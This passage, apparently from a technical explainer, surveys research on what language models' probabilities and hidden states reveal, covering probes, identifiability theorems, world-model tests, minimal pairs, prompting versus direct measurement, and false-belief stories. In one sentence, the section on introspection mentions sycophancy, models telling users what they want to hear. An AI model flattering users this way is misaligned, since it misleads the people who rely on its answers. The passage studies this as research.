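The theorem has exceptions. For instance, replacing a token with another that has the same input vector changes nothing. The theorem also assumes infinitely precise numbers, which computers do not have. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore tested real models on 100,000 prompts, making about 5 billion comparisons, and found no two identical hidden states. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a match was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every possible next token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding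 a match.

This result weakens the evidence from probes. If each prompt has its own hidden state, a powerful enough probe could in principle decode anything the text determines, including David's belief. The theorem also covers untrained networks with random parameters, which do not understand the wine story. Successful decoding therefore cannot show on its own that a model has formed an abstraction. Decoding is informative when the probe is simple and clearly outperforms the same probe applied to an untrained network or to the text alone.

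Nikolaou and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, that a hidden state still contains the information when a probe fails to find it. Both conclusions follow from the theorem, and together they mean that how a hidden state encodes information matters more than whether it contains it.

### Present but not readable

The theorem implies that no two prompts share a hidden state, so no distinction between prompts should be lost. This seems to conflict with the RRXOR experiment, in which a linear regression could not recover the belief states from the final layer alone.

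Information about the context can be present in the hidden state even if a linear regression can't recover it. If one number in the hidden state is 0.500001 after one context and 0.500002 after another, someone with the exact values and a copy of the model could tell the contexts apart. But a linear regression applies the same weights to every context, so it can recover a belief state only if similar beliefs move the hidden state in similar directions, and by enough to stand out from other variation. A later layer of the network has much the same limitation, because it also starts by multiplying the hidden state by fixed matrices.

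In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from the final-layer hidden states of GPT-2. Reading the hidden states this precisely required the model's own parameters, the hidden state at every position, and a search that took almost half a minute per token. When the search found the right tokens, the recomputed hidden states matched the originals to about eleven decimal places in squared error. After a wrong token, the mismatch grew until it was about ten orders of magnitude larger. No layer of a transformer performs such a search, so the experiment shows that the text is present in the hidden states, but not that the model could use it in that form.

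The distinction also helps define abstraction. In the wine story, a model that represents David's belief should give similar hidden states, at least in some directions, to many differently worded stories in which he misses the move. Injectivity guarantees that these stories get different hidden states, but the theorem doesn't show whether the model also groups them by what David believes.

### Two models with the same probabilities

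Suppose that two language models give exactly the same next-token distribution for every possible context. How similar must they be inside?

In the "Louisiana" example, the first model had the hidden state (2, 1). A second model could have the hidden state (5, 3) and the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and its logits would also be 5, 3 and 0. If the two models agree on every other context too, then the same rule always converts the first model's hidden state into the second's:

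(h₁, h₂) → (2h₁ + h₂, h₁ + h₂)

This rule is an invertible linear map, which can rotate, stretch or skew the space but never bends it or merges two points.

Statisticians call this sort of result *identifiability* because it specifies how far the data determine a model's internals. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theorem, which builds on earlier work. If two models have identical distributions and hidden states of the same size, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map, provided the models meet a *diversity condition*. This condition requires that the hidden states for different contexts vary in every dimension, and that the unembedding's columns do too. The proof uses the same algebra as the example, in which equal probabilities mean equal log-odds and enough log-odds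 determine the hidden state. GPT-2 should meet the condition easily because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

The theorem means that a model's outputs determine which properties a *linear* probe can read from the final hidden state. If a linear probe can distinguish English from French in one model, a corresponding probe works equally well in any other model with the same output distribution. The outputs do not determine distances or angles, because a linear map can stretch the space in one direction and squeeze it in another. Two contexts may therefore be close together in one model and far apart in another model with the same outputs.

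The diversity condition fails when there are few tokens. The Mess3 network had three tokens and 64 dimensions, so its probabilities depend on only two directions in the final hidden state and do not constrain the other 62. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to such cases and to models of different sizes. The linear map then connects only the parts of the hidden states that affect the probabilities, and the other parts are unconstrained.

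They also show that, under suitable conditions, certain linear patterns appear either in every model with a given distribution or in none. One example is the question "Is the text written in English?" Suppose that in one model, a flat boundary separates the hidden states of texts after which the model would answer "yes" from those after which it would answer "no". Then every model with the same distribution has such a boundary. This could help explain why researchers keep finding linear patterns in different language models, although no two separately trained models have exactly the same distribution.

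### Nearly the same is not enough

Two models with *nearly* identical distributions can have final hidden states that are far from equivalent, if we measure the similarity of the distributions by KL divergence, as researchers usually do. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the divergence is.

Their proof constructs a pair of models by rearranging tokens. A small version has four tokens and two dimensions. In model 1, the unembedding's columns are arrows of equal length, with "Paris" pointing north, "Lyon" east, "Rome" south and "Milan" west. For simplicity, every context has one obvious next word, and its hidden state is an arrow of length 1 in that word's direction. Model 2 is the same except that "Lyon" and "Rome" have swapped directions, and so have the hidden states of the contexts that lead to them.

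Now consider a context that calls for "Paris". If the columns have length 10, the logits are:

| Next word | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | 10 |
| Lyon | 0 | −10 |
| Rome | −10 | 0 |
| Milan | 0 | 0 |

Both models give "Paris" a probability of more than 99.9%, and the KL divergence between them is less than a thousandth of a bit. Making the columns longer brings the divergence as close to zero as we like. But no linear map turns one model's hidden states into the other's. A linear map would have to keep opposite hidden states opposite, and the hidden states for "Paris" contexts are opposite those for "Rome" contexts in model 1 but opposite those for "Lyon" contexts in model 2.

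The disagreement appears in the probabilities only among the unlikely words. Model 1 gives "Lyon" about 22,000 times the probability of "Rome", and model 2 does the reverse. As the columns get longer, this disagreement grows while the KL divergence shrinks. The KL divergence likewise failed to detect the traces of a distant word in the synonym experiment. This also matters for tests based on log-odds, because two models could have almost no KL divergence between them and still disagree completely about the odds of "garage" against "fridge" in a sentence where neither word is likely.

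When Nielsen and colleagues simulated their construction, lengthening the columns from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. A standard measure of linear similarity, which is 1 for equivalent hidden states, stayed at about 0.001 throughout.

Models built for a proof may have little in common with trained ones, so the researchers also trained the same image classifier twice. The two versions performed about equally well (test losses of 1.19 and 1.18) but arranged the image categories differently. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Equal performance therefore doesn't guarantee similar representations. However, the KL divergence between the two versions was above 1, so their output distributions weren't nearly identical. Their final representations also had only two dimensions, which limits how many categories can sit next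 to each other. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks ended up with more similar representations, so representations may differ less between large language models.

The researchers then propose a distance that does guarantee similarity. Its main ingredient compares the two models' log probabilities for one token y across many contexts x:

spread over x of [log p(y | x) / s(y) − log p′(y | x) / s′(y)]

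- p and p′ are the two models' probabilities.
- s(y) and s′(y) measure how much each model's log-odds for y, against a fixed reference token, vary from context to context. Dividing by them puts all tokens on a common scale.
- "Spread" means the standard deviation, which is zero if the two scaled log probabilities always differ by the same amount.

The distance takes the largest such value over the tokens, so a very rare token counts as much as a common one. It repeats this with the roles of tokens and contexts reversed, and adds two minor terms that make it a proper distance. In the simulation, it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence went to zero.

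If this distance is at most ε and the hidden states have M dimensions, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 0 means equivalent and values near 1 mean unrelated. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, this guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. Even the two-dimensional image classifiers were too far apart for the guarantee to apply. So researchers can't yet use this theorem to certify that two real language models have similar representations, though the distance may still be a better guide than the KL divergence.

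All these theorems concern the *final* hidden state. Two models could agree there but compute that state differently, with one inferring David's belief in an early layer and the other drawing on thousands of memorised stories. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem.

### What longer continuations add

A single next-token distribution reveals the final hidden state, which may no longer contain, in readable form, information the model will use for later predictions. Researchers can infer some of this information from outputs alone by adding tokens to the context and examining the predictions that follow.

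Consider a simple game from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. A counter starts on square 1 of a row of five squares. At each step it moves left (L), moves right (R) or stays put, choosing at random among the moves that keep it on the board. A perfect predictor that reads only the moves would give these probabilities for L:

| Moves so far | Square | L comes next | L comes next after an extra L | L comes next after an extra R, R |
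|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| R, R, L | 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| R, R | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The immediate prediction is the same in every row, but the extra moves show that the first two sequences leave the counter on the same square and the last leaves it on a different one.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) builds a much larger table of this kind, called the *extended logit matrix*. Each row is a history, such as the start of a Wikipedia passage. Each column pairs a possible future (some tokens added after the history) with one candidate for the token that follows. The entry is that candidate's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. If the columns covered every possible future, a row would fully describe how the model continues from that history.

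The researchers measured the *rank* of this table, which is the number of basic rows needed to produce all the others by adding and subtracting multiples of them. If the rank is 500, then 500 numbers per history are enough to reproduce every prediction in its row. Strictly speaking, the tables had no such exact limit, but low-rank tables approximated them well. For a range of open models, the importance of each further dimension fell off roughly as a power law:

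importance of dimension i ≈ C / i^α

The exponent α was usually slightly above 1/2, for example 0.536 for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7b. When α is above 1/2, the number of dimensions needed for a given accuracy stays the same however large the table becomes, whereas below 1/2 it grows in proportion to the table's size. The exponent barely changed with the size of the table, which had up to 10,000 histories and futures.

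This compactness comes from training. In OLMo-1b, α was about 0.374 before training, below the threshold, and the low-rank pattern appeared early in pre-training. The limit that the unembedding puts on the logits does not explain the compactness, because that limit applies to a single next token and not to predictions that follow many different futures.

When the researchers shuffled the futures' tokens into nonsense, the histories were still related to one another in much the same way. The researchers then used a weighted mixture of other histories to predict the 15 tokens following a new history, without running the model on the new history at that stage. This worked well when they chose the weights using many futures. When they used only the immediate next-token logits, the mixture predicted the first token well but did much worse on later ones. So in real language models, as in the toy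 processes, the model's current prediction is a poor summary of its later predictions.

Still, "low rank" needs some caution, because the approximation improves slowly as it gains dimensions. A follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), reports that for the model OLMo2-1b, the average error was roughly proportional to d^(−0.1), where d is the number of dimensions. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many dimensions.

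The follow-up also proves that an efficient algorithm can learn a close copy of a low-rank model just by requesting its logits for chosen contexts, although the proof assumes that the error falls much faster than this. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to a tiny story-writing model, produced readable but odd text, such as a bear that "soundly looked down the newspaper". However, even a perfect copy would only reproduce the original's behaviour. A low rank shows that a compact summary of each history would be enough to make the model's predictions, but a transformer doesn't have to compute one because it can reread the context.

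### Do two routes to the same place count as the same?

The rows of the table above suggest a way to test a model against a world whose rules we know. Histories that lead to the same situation should have the same continuations, and histories that lead to different situations should differ in at least one continuation. This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about machines with finitely many states. For any two states in the most compact machine for a given set of rules, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other.

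It may take a long sequence of tokens to tell two contexts apart, which makes next-token tests unreliable. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that has no information about the board and always picks a column at random will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

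The researchers therefore proposed two tests based on longer continuations:

- **Compression.** Take two histories that lead to the same state. Does the model allow the same continuations after both?
- **Distinction.** Take two histories that lead to different states. Does the model find the continuations that are legal after only one of them? Precision is the share of the differences the model predicts that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that it finds.

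A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was a sequence of tokens giving a starting point, a destination and directions such as "north" and "east". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

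| Trained on | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models did very well by the usual standards. Their next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could recover the taxi's location. The first model found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time, but it passed the compression test for only one in ten pairs of histories.

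The two models trained on shortest routes scored low partly because of their training data. A perfect predictor of shortest routes should give legal detours a probability near zero, but the tests count every legal route as a valid continuation. The model trained on random walks is a fairer case. It distinguished different states almost perfectly, but in half the compression tests it treated two routes to the same place differently. The compression test is strict, because a model fails if even one continuation has a probability just above 1% after one route and just below 1% after the other.

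Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes that this third model produced. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors, they got a much more accurate map, so random mistakes did not explain the impossible streets.

The first model handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced.

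The researchers concluded that the models were far from having recovered the street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) argues that an incoherent map in the outputs does not imply an incoherent map inside the model. A model with a good map could still make mistakes in finding its position or choosing its way, and its routes would look much like those of a model with a bad map. By changing the hidden states of a taxi model, the study established that it does use an internal map to navigate. This is a serious objection to using a model's outputs to infer what it lacks internally, but the behavioural result still holds, because the model goes wrong after a detour whatever the cause.

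The training objective also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the same random walks with a different objective, and the map reconstructed from that model's routes was visibly closer to the real one, so using a transformer doesn't make the incoherence inevitable.

Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in other settings. They tested two models trained on the board game Othello, one on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. Both did well on the standard tests, but only the model trained on artificial games did well on compression and distinction. They also gave chatbots logic puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues settled the answer, but with partial clues it passed the compression test only 21% of the time. GPT-4 has long been superseded, so its score isn't a guide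 to current systems, but it does show that a model can perform a task perfectly and still respond differently to equivalent descriptions of a situation.

### What a model reuses when it learns something new

In their 2025 follow-up, Vafa and colleagues gave a trained model a small amount of further training on a new task and looked at how it generalised. If the model organises its input by the true state of the world, it should give the same answer for all histories that lead to the same state.

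A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. It was then trained to predict the force of gravity on each planet, but it did badly, and the formulas that best fitted its answers were nonsense that changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same task.

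This is good evidence that the transformer had not learned Newtonian mechanics in a form it could easily reuse, but weaker evidence that it had inferred nothing hidden. Kepler predicted orbits accurately from their geometric shape decades before Newton explained them, and a model trained on positions can do well with any description that predicts them.

The results for the counter on five squares and for Othello suggest that the models instead grouped states by the next moves they allowed. The researchers assigned each state a 0 or a 1 at random and trained the model on a few examples. The models tended to give the same answer for different states that allowed the same next moves. On the row of five squares, for example, the three middle squares all allow every move. When the researchers trained an Othello model to reproduce the whole board, it often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board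 frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

These results are compatible with the earlier Othello-GPT experiments, in which the network used an internal board to predict moves. Those experiments tested what the network computes while it predicts moves, whereas the new ones tested what it relies on after further training. If the last layers mostly keep the information needed to predict the next move, as in the RRXOR network, then training on a new task that builds on those layers would reproduce their coarser grouping, even if an earlier layer still contained the full board.

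## How do researchers turn probabilities into a test of what a model has represented?

Checking every continuation is practical only for small artificial worlds such as the row of five squares. For ordinary text, researchers usually test one property at a time. They write two texts that differ only in that property and check whether the odds between two possible next words change as they should.

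### The log-odds contrast

The two versions of the wine story form such a pair, since David is out when Marta moves the wine in one and watches her move it in the other. Changing what he knows should make either "garage" or "fridge" more probable and the other word less probable. A researcher calculates the log-odds of "garage" against "fridge" at the end of each version, then subtracts one result from the other.

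Suppose a model gives these invented probabilities after "David thinks the wine is in the":

| Version | "garage" | "fridge" | Log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| David is out | 0.10 | 0.40 | −2 |
| David watches | 0.02 | 0.64 | −5 |

The difference is 3 bits, so the odds of "garage" are eight times higher when David is out. But the model favours "fridge" in both versions, perhaps because people rarely write about wine in garages. We can treat each log-odds value as a sum:

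log-odds = constant preference between the words + effect of what David knows

The preference is the same in both versions, so the subtraction removes it. A model with a further 4-bit preference for "fridge" would have log-odds of −6 and −9, and the difference would still be 3 bits.

The difference shows whether David's knowledge affects the odds, but not which word is more probable, so a model can be sensitive to his knowledge and still assign the wrong word a higher probability.

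The subtraction works only if the preference stays constant. To change what David knows, the researcher has to change some words in the story, and those words may shift the odds for a reason unrelated to his knowledge.

### Why a raw probability is not a score

Linguists have known since the 1950s that the probability of a whole sentence, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, is too simple a test of whether the sentence is grammatical. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but it was extremely improbable when he coined it.

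Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain the problem with a simple account of how people produce text. A writer has a message and puts it into words, usually following the grammar but occasionally making an error. The probability of a string of words is then a sum over everything the writer might have meant and over whether the writer made an error:

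P(s) = Σₘ Σ_g P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

- s is the string.
- m is a possible message, and P(m) is how likely anyone is to express it.
- g is 1 if the writer expresses the message grammatically and 0 if not.

Their example combines "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Of the eight resulting strings, only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. On Earth, people write about one moon far more often than about several. Suppose the message about one moon has a probability of one in a million, the message about several has a probability of one in ten billion, and a writer makes any particular slip one time in a thousand:

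| String | Grammatical? | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | yes | 1 in a million |
| The moon emerge | no | 1 in a billion |
| The moons emerge | yes | 1 in ten billion |

The ungrammatical string is more probable than "The moons emerge" because the message it likely conveys is much more common. GPT-2, a small model, also gives the ungrammatical string a higher probability, but this doesn't show that it has failed to learn how verbs agree with nouns.

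Researchers compare two sentences that differ in a single targeted way, such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge", which linguists call a minimal pair. Both strings probably express the same message, so the message's probability cancels, and the log-odds between them reflect only how much the error lowers the probability. "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself" are a badly matched pair, because sentences about "he" are much more common than sentences about Cordelia.

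Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this account and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese:

- **The two sentences in a minimal pair should have related probabilities**, because they share a message. They did, and the correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences were less similar in meaning.
- **The log-odds within a pair should match people's judgements** of how much better one sentence sounds than the other. They did in both languages. The match got worse for less similar sentences in English, as predicted, but not clearly so in Chinese.
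- **Probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly** when they are not in matched pairs. If we draw one sentence of each kind at random, the grammatical one would score higher at most 75% of the time, even with the best of five scoring methods, some of which corrected for sentence length or word frequency. Guessing would give 50%.

Leivada and colleagues criticized minimal pairs, arguing that if probability reflects grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and that people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative. The last prediction of the account above is that no such threshold should exist, even for a model that has learned the grammar well. Matching the sentences raised the share of pairs judged correctly to about 80%, only a modest gain over the best corrected score.

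### From grammar to situations

The argument applies only partly to tests of situations and beliefs. The two sentences in a grammatical minimal pair share a message, so comparing their probabilities cancels the message and leaves the effect of the error. In the wine story, every version is grammatical, and "garage" and "fridge" complete different messages. The message must not cancel here, because the test is about which message fits the story. Comparing the two versions of the story removes only the effects of what they share.

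Matched pairs are also harder to write for situations than for grammar. One changed letter can make a sentence ungrammatical, but changing what David knows takes a new sentence or a different order of events. A story also often has only a likely answer, rather than the clear right answer that a grammar test usually has.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, studied a case between the two. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" sounds natural, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. Both answers are grammatical and contain the same words, so only the context makes one better. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of this general kind and tested 17 post-trained models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. Every model gave the better sentence a higher probability more often than chance.

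This shows that the context affects the probabilities in the right direction, but not how the model stores the relevant information. Hu and colleagues' account has the same limit, because it assumes only that a model has learned a good approximation of how likely different texts are. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) points out that even a probe for grammaticality may detect only how probable each sentence is.

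### Controls for surface cues

Each control removes a particular way of getting the right answer without tracking the situation:

| Control | In the wine story | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the order of mention | Mention the garage first in half the versions and the fridge first in the other half, and do the same for the last mention | A preference for the first or most recent place |
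| Equalise word counts | Mention each place twice | A preference for the more frequent word |
| Reword the ending | Replace "thinks the wine is in the" with "goes to get the wine from the" | An association with one phrase |
| Vary something irrelevant | End with Marta, who always knows where the wine is | A general reaction to the changed words |
| Remove the context | Give the model only the final sentence | A choice that is more natural in any context |
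| Use a word-statistics baseline | Calculate the same odds from counts of words and short phrases | An answer available from those counts alone |

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), Trott, Jones and colleagues used the controls for order, word counts and wording in a new version of the false-belief test. They wrote 12 new stories, so the model, a version of GPT-3, could not have memorised the answers. Each story had 16 versions, covering every combination of the character's knowledge, the final wording, the place mentioned first and the place mentioned last.

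The control for order was necessary. GPT-3's log-odds for the original location were 1.32 higher when the story mentioned that location first, which makes the odds almost four times as high (assuming natural logarithms). If the original location had come first more often in the false-belief versions, this bias would have looked like an understanding of the character's belief. The bias remains when the order is varied, but it affects both conditions equally and so cancels on average. Which location the story mentioned most recently had no significant effect.

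Removing the question and background also revealed a bias in Pasternak's test. Larger models still did slightly better than chance, perhaps because some words are more natural to emphasise than others. They did much better with the context, so this bias explains only a small part of their success. Pasternak also replaced capitals and bold type with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$". All 17 models still did better than chance, so they had not merely learned how people use familiar kinds of emphasis.

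Rivière and colleagues got a less favourable result when they replaced the first character's name with that of the character who had moved the object, as if the wine story ended "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta moved the wine herself, so the answer is always the fridge. But in Olmo 2 13B, one of the best models on the original test, the odds still depended on what the other character knew and on whether the sentence contained "thinks". The model may have represented that someone in the story was mistaken without reliably linking the mistake to that character.

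The researchers also checked whether the models could complete factual sentences such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". Accuracy on these generally rose earlier in training and ended up higher than accuracy on the belief test. This baseline is useful because a model can fail the belief question after losing track of the object, and that failure doesn't show how it handles beliefs.

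Controls can't rule out every surface cue, since each one removes only a cue that somebody thought of. Researchers also disagree, more basically, about what success would mean. Trott and colleagues note in the 2022 study that one could take a model's success as evidence that it implicitly represents beliefs, or as evidence that the test never measured belief reasoning properly. The probabilities alone can't settle this, because both sides accept the same results.

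### Separating the effects

With 12 stories in 16 versions each, a researcher has 192 log-odds values, but not 192 independent pieces of evidence. All 16 versions of the wine story share the same garage and fridge, so an oddity of that story affects all of them. Mixed-effects regression takes this into account. In simplified form, it treats each log-odds value as a sum:

log-odds = overall average + story's own level + effect of knowledge in that story + effects of wording and order + leftover variation

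The regression is called "mixed" because it estimates *fixed* effects, such as the average effect of the character's knowledge, together with *random* effects, which allow each story to have its own baseline odds and its own response to that knowledge. If the odds change in one story but barely change in the other 11, the regression will attribute much of the change to that story.

To test whether knowledge matters, researchers fit the regression with and without the average effect of knowledge and check how much worse the fit is without it. For GPT-3, the fit worsened by an amount that would occur less than once in a thousand times if knowledge had no effect. In their later study, Trott and colleagues ran this test separately on each of 41 models, using a stricter threshold because, with that many tests, a few models would otherwise pass by luck.

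A statistically significant effect can still be too small to produce the right answer in most stories. The regression also can't correct for a cue that always accompanies the property being tested. If every false-belief story contained the word "away" and no other story did, no statistical method could separate the effect of the word from the effect of the character's knowledge.

### Reading the probabilities or asking the model

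Researchers can also ask the model directly where David thinks the wine is. Linguists call a question about language, such as "Is this sentence grammatical?", a metalinguistic prompt. Direct questions are convenient and resemble the ones psychologists ask people, but they also test whether the model can understand and answer them.

A researcher can test subject-verb agreement directly by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or can give the model the same words and ask which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy (2023) compared these two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, using six models that ranged from a Flan-T5 model with 80 million parameters to GPT-3.5.

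Hu and Levy compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with asking the model questions. They used four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "The archer released the interview"), judging the grammar of single sentences, and choosing the more grammatical sentence from a pair. The plausibility task had 395 pairs, and the two grammar tasks used 735. Direct measurement nearly always did best, and the two methods agreed less as the task and the question moved further from ordinary next-word prediction. In one exception, a small test in Chinese, GPT-3.5 scored about 80% when asked to choose the better sentence but only 60% on direct measurement. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

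Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, connected this to an old problem in child psychology. A child may fail a test because of its *task demands*, such as understanding the question or remembering the instructions, rather than because the child lacks the ability. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and made two comparisons:

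- **Asking or measuring.** They asked the models to predict words or judge grammar, and also measured the relevant probabilities directly.
- **Writing or choosing.** They let the models write their own answers to reasoning problems, and also compared the probabilities of a few fixed answers.

The more demanding method usually gave worse results, and the drop was larger in smaller models. This effect of model size was statistically clear for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Hu and Frank also followed one model through training, and its abilities showed up earlier when they used the less demanding methods.

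Asking newer and larger models often works better than measuring their probabilities directly. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on grammar. Asking did better in models with at least 70 billion parameters, while direct measurement did better in smaller ones.

Pasternak found a similar reversal in some smaller but newer models. The highest score in the emphasis study, 95.3%, came from asking Google's Gemma 4 31B to choose between two sentences, well above its score on direct measurement. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely use bold type or capitals for emphasis unprompted, so both sentences are unlikely replies and comparing their probabilities is noisy. When the model only has to judge the sentences, how likely it is to write them doesn't matter.

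The random symbols tested this explanation, since a model is even less likely to write them. As predicted, accuracy fell more for direct measurement than for choosing between sentences. Choosing did significantly better in 12 combinations of model and prompt, up from five with ordinary emphasis. But the models did poorly when they judged one sentence at a time, so seeing both sentences together probably also helped.

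On some tasks, asking a model a question has little or no advantage over having it complete a sentence. When Trott and colleagues tested 21 post-trained models on their false-belief stories, average accuracy was 62% with questions and 59.4% with sentence completion, and the best models did not improve with questions.

In most of these studies, researchers used probabilities even when they asked the model a question, comparing the probabilities of "1" and "2", or "A" and "B", as its answer. A model may give one label a higher probability regardless of the sentences, so researchers ask twice, with the sentences in opposite orders, and combine the results. This cancels a constant bias toward "A", just as the contrast in the wine story cancels one toward "fridge".

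### Do the answers report the probabilities?

A model's answers to direct questions can be accurate without being reports of its own probabilities. Similarly, someone who has read a grammar book may judge a construction correctly without considering how they speak. Song and colleagues tested whether language models can introspect, meaning that they have special access to their own probabilities.

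For each pair of sentences, researchers calculated the log-odds between the sentences themselves and the log-odds between the answers "1" and "2" when they asked the model which sentence was better. If a model can introspect, its answers should predict its own sentence probabilities better than they predict another model's.

Different models learn different things, so a model's answers might match its own probabilities better than another model's even without introspection. To control for this, the researchers included near-twins, which are models with the same design and training but different random starting parameters. A model's answers predicted its near-twin's probabilities about as well as its own.

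The two methods also agreed only weakly, even though both were usually accurate. They scored about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a second experiment, the researchers asked models to choose between two possible next words, which should make introspection easier. They again found no sign of introspection, even for nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, which have no right answer that could lead the models to agree.

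*Looking Inward* (2024) had reached a more positive conclusion, finding that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts. But the advantage disappeared for some properties of longer responses, and the models were no better at predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Song and colleagues point out that the earlier study did not control for how similar the models were, and that its training may have created an ability models otherwise lack. They acknowledge that their negative result may not hold for other models, such as larger closed ones.

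Pasternak disagrees with the view that only sentence probabilities reveal what a model has really learned about language, and that its answers are more like facts memorised from a textbook. A language model has to interpret text as well as continue it, and it may use different information for each. Questions would then test something like comprehension, and sentence probabilities something like production. This seems plausible, but the experiments on emphasis do not test it directly. If a model answers "the garage" when asked about David but favours "fridge" when completing the story, neither result is automatically the true measure of what it has learned, and the safer conclusion is that it handles the two tasks differently.

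### When the probabilities are not available

To measure probabilities directly, researchers need the model's probability for any word they choose, including words it would rarely write. Companies often withhold these probabilities for their closed models. OpenAI stopped providing them for arbitrary tokens in one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Researchers can still estimate a word's probability by collecting many replies and counting how often the word appears, but a word with a probability of one in a million would take millions of replies.

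As a result, most of the evidence from direct measurement now comes from open models, which are not the most capable ones. Trott and colleagues give other reasons for using open models. Researchers can find out a model's size and sometimes check whether its training data contained the test. They can also repeat the experiment later, which is no longer possible for the 2022 study because OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-3 that it used.

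## Do the probabilities show that a model tracks what a character believes?

The wine story is a version of the false-belief task, which psychologists have used since the early 1980s to study when children begin to understand that other people can be wrong. In the original experiment, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy named Maxi, whose chocolate is in a blue cupboard when he goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The children then had to point to where Maxi would look for it. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds did, according to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026).

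The task works because a child who only keeps track of where the chocolate is will give the wrong answer. The wine story tests a language model in the same way.

### Which word each version calls for

The right word depends only on what David saw, however the last sentence is worded:

| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
|---|---|---|
| David is out when Marta moves the wine | garage | garage |
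| David watches Marta move the wine | fridge | fridge |

David goes out to buy snacks in both cases, so a model has to distinguish his leaving before the move from his leaving after it. It can't succeed just by linking his absence with the garage.

Several groups have reused the stories that Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote for their study of GPT-3. Newer models could have been trained on these stories, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the published training data of three recent model families and did not find them.

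### What 41 models did

Trott and colleagues ran all 192 versions of the stories through 41 open models, the largest with about 32 billion parameters. They compared the results with answers from 613 people, who each completed one passage.

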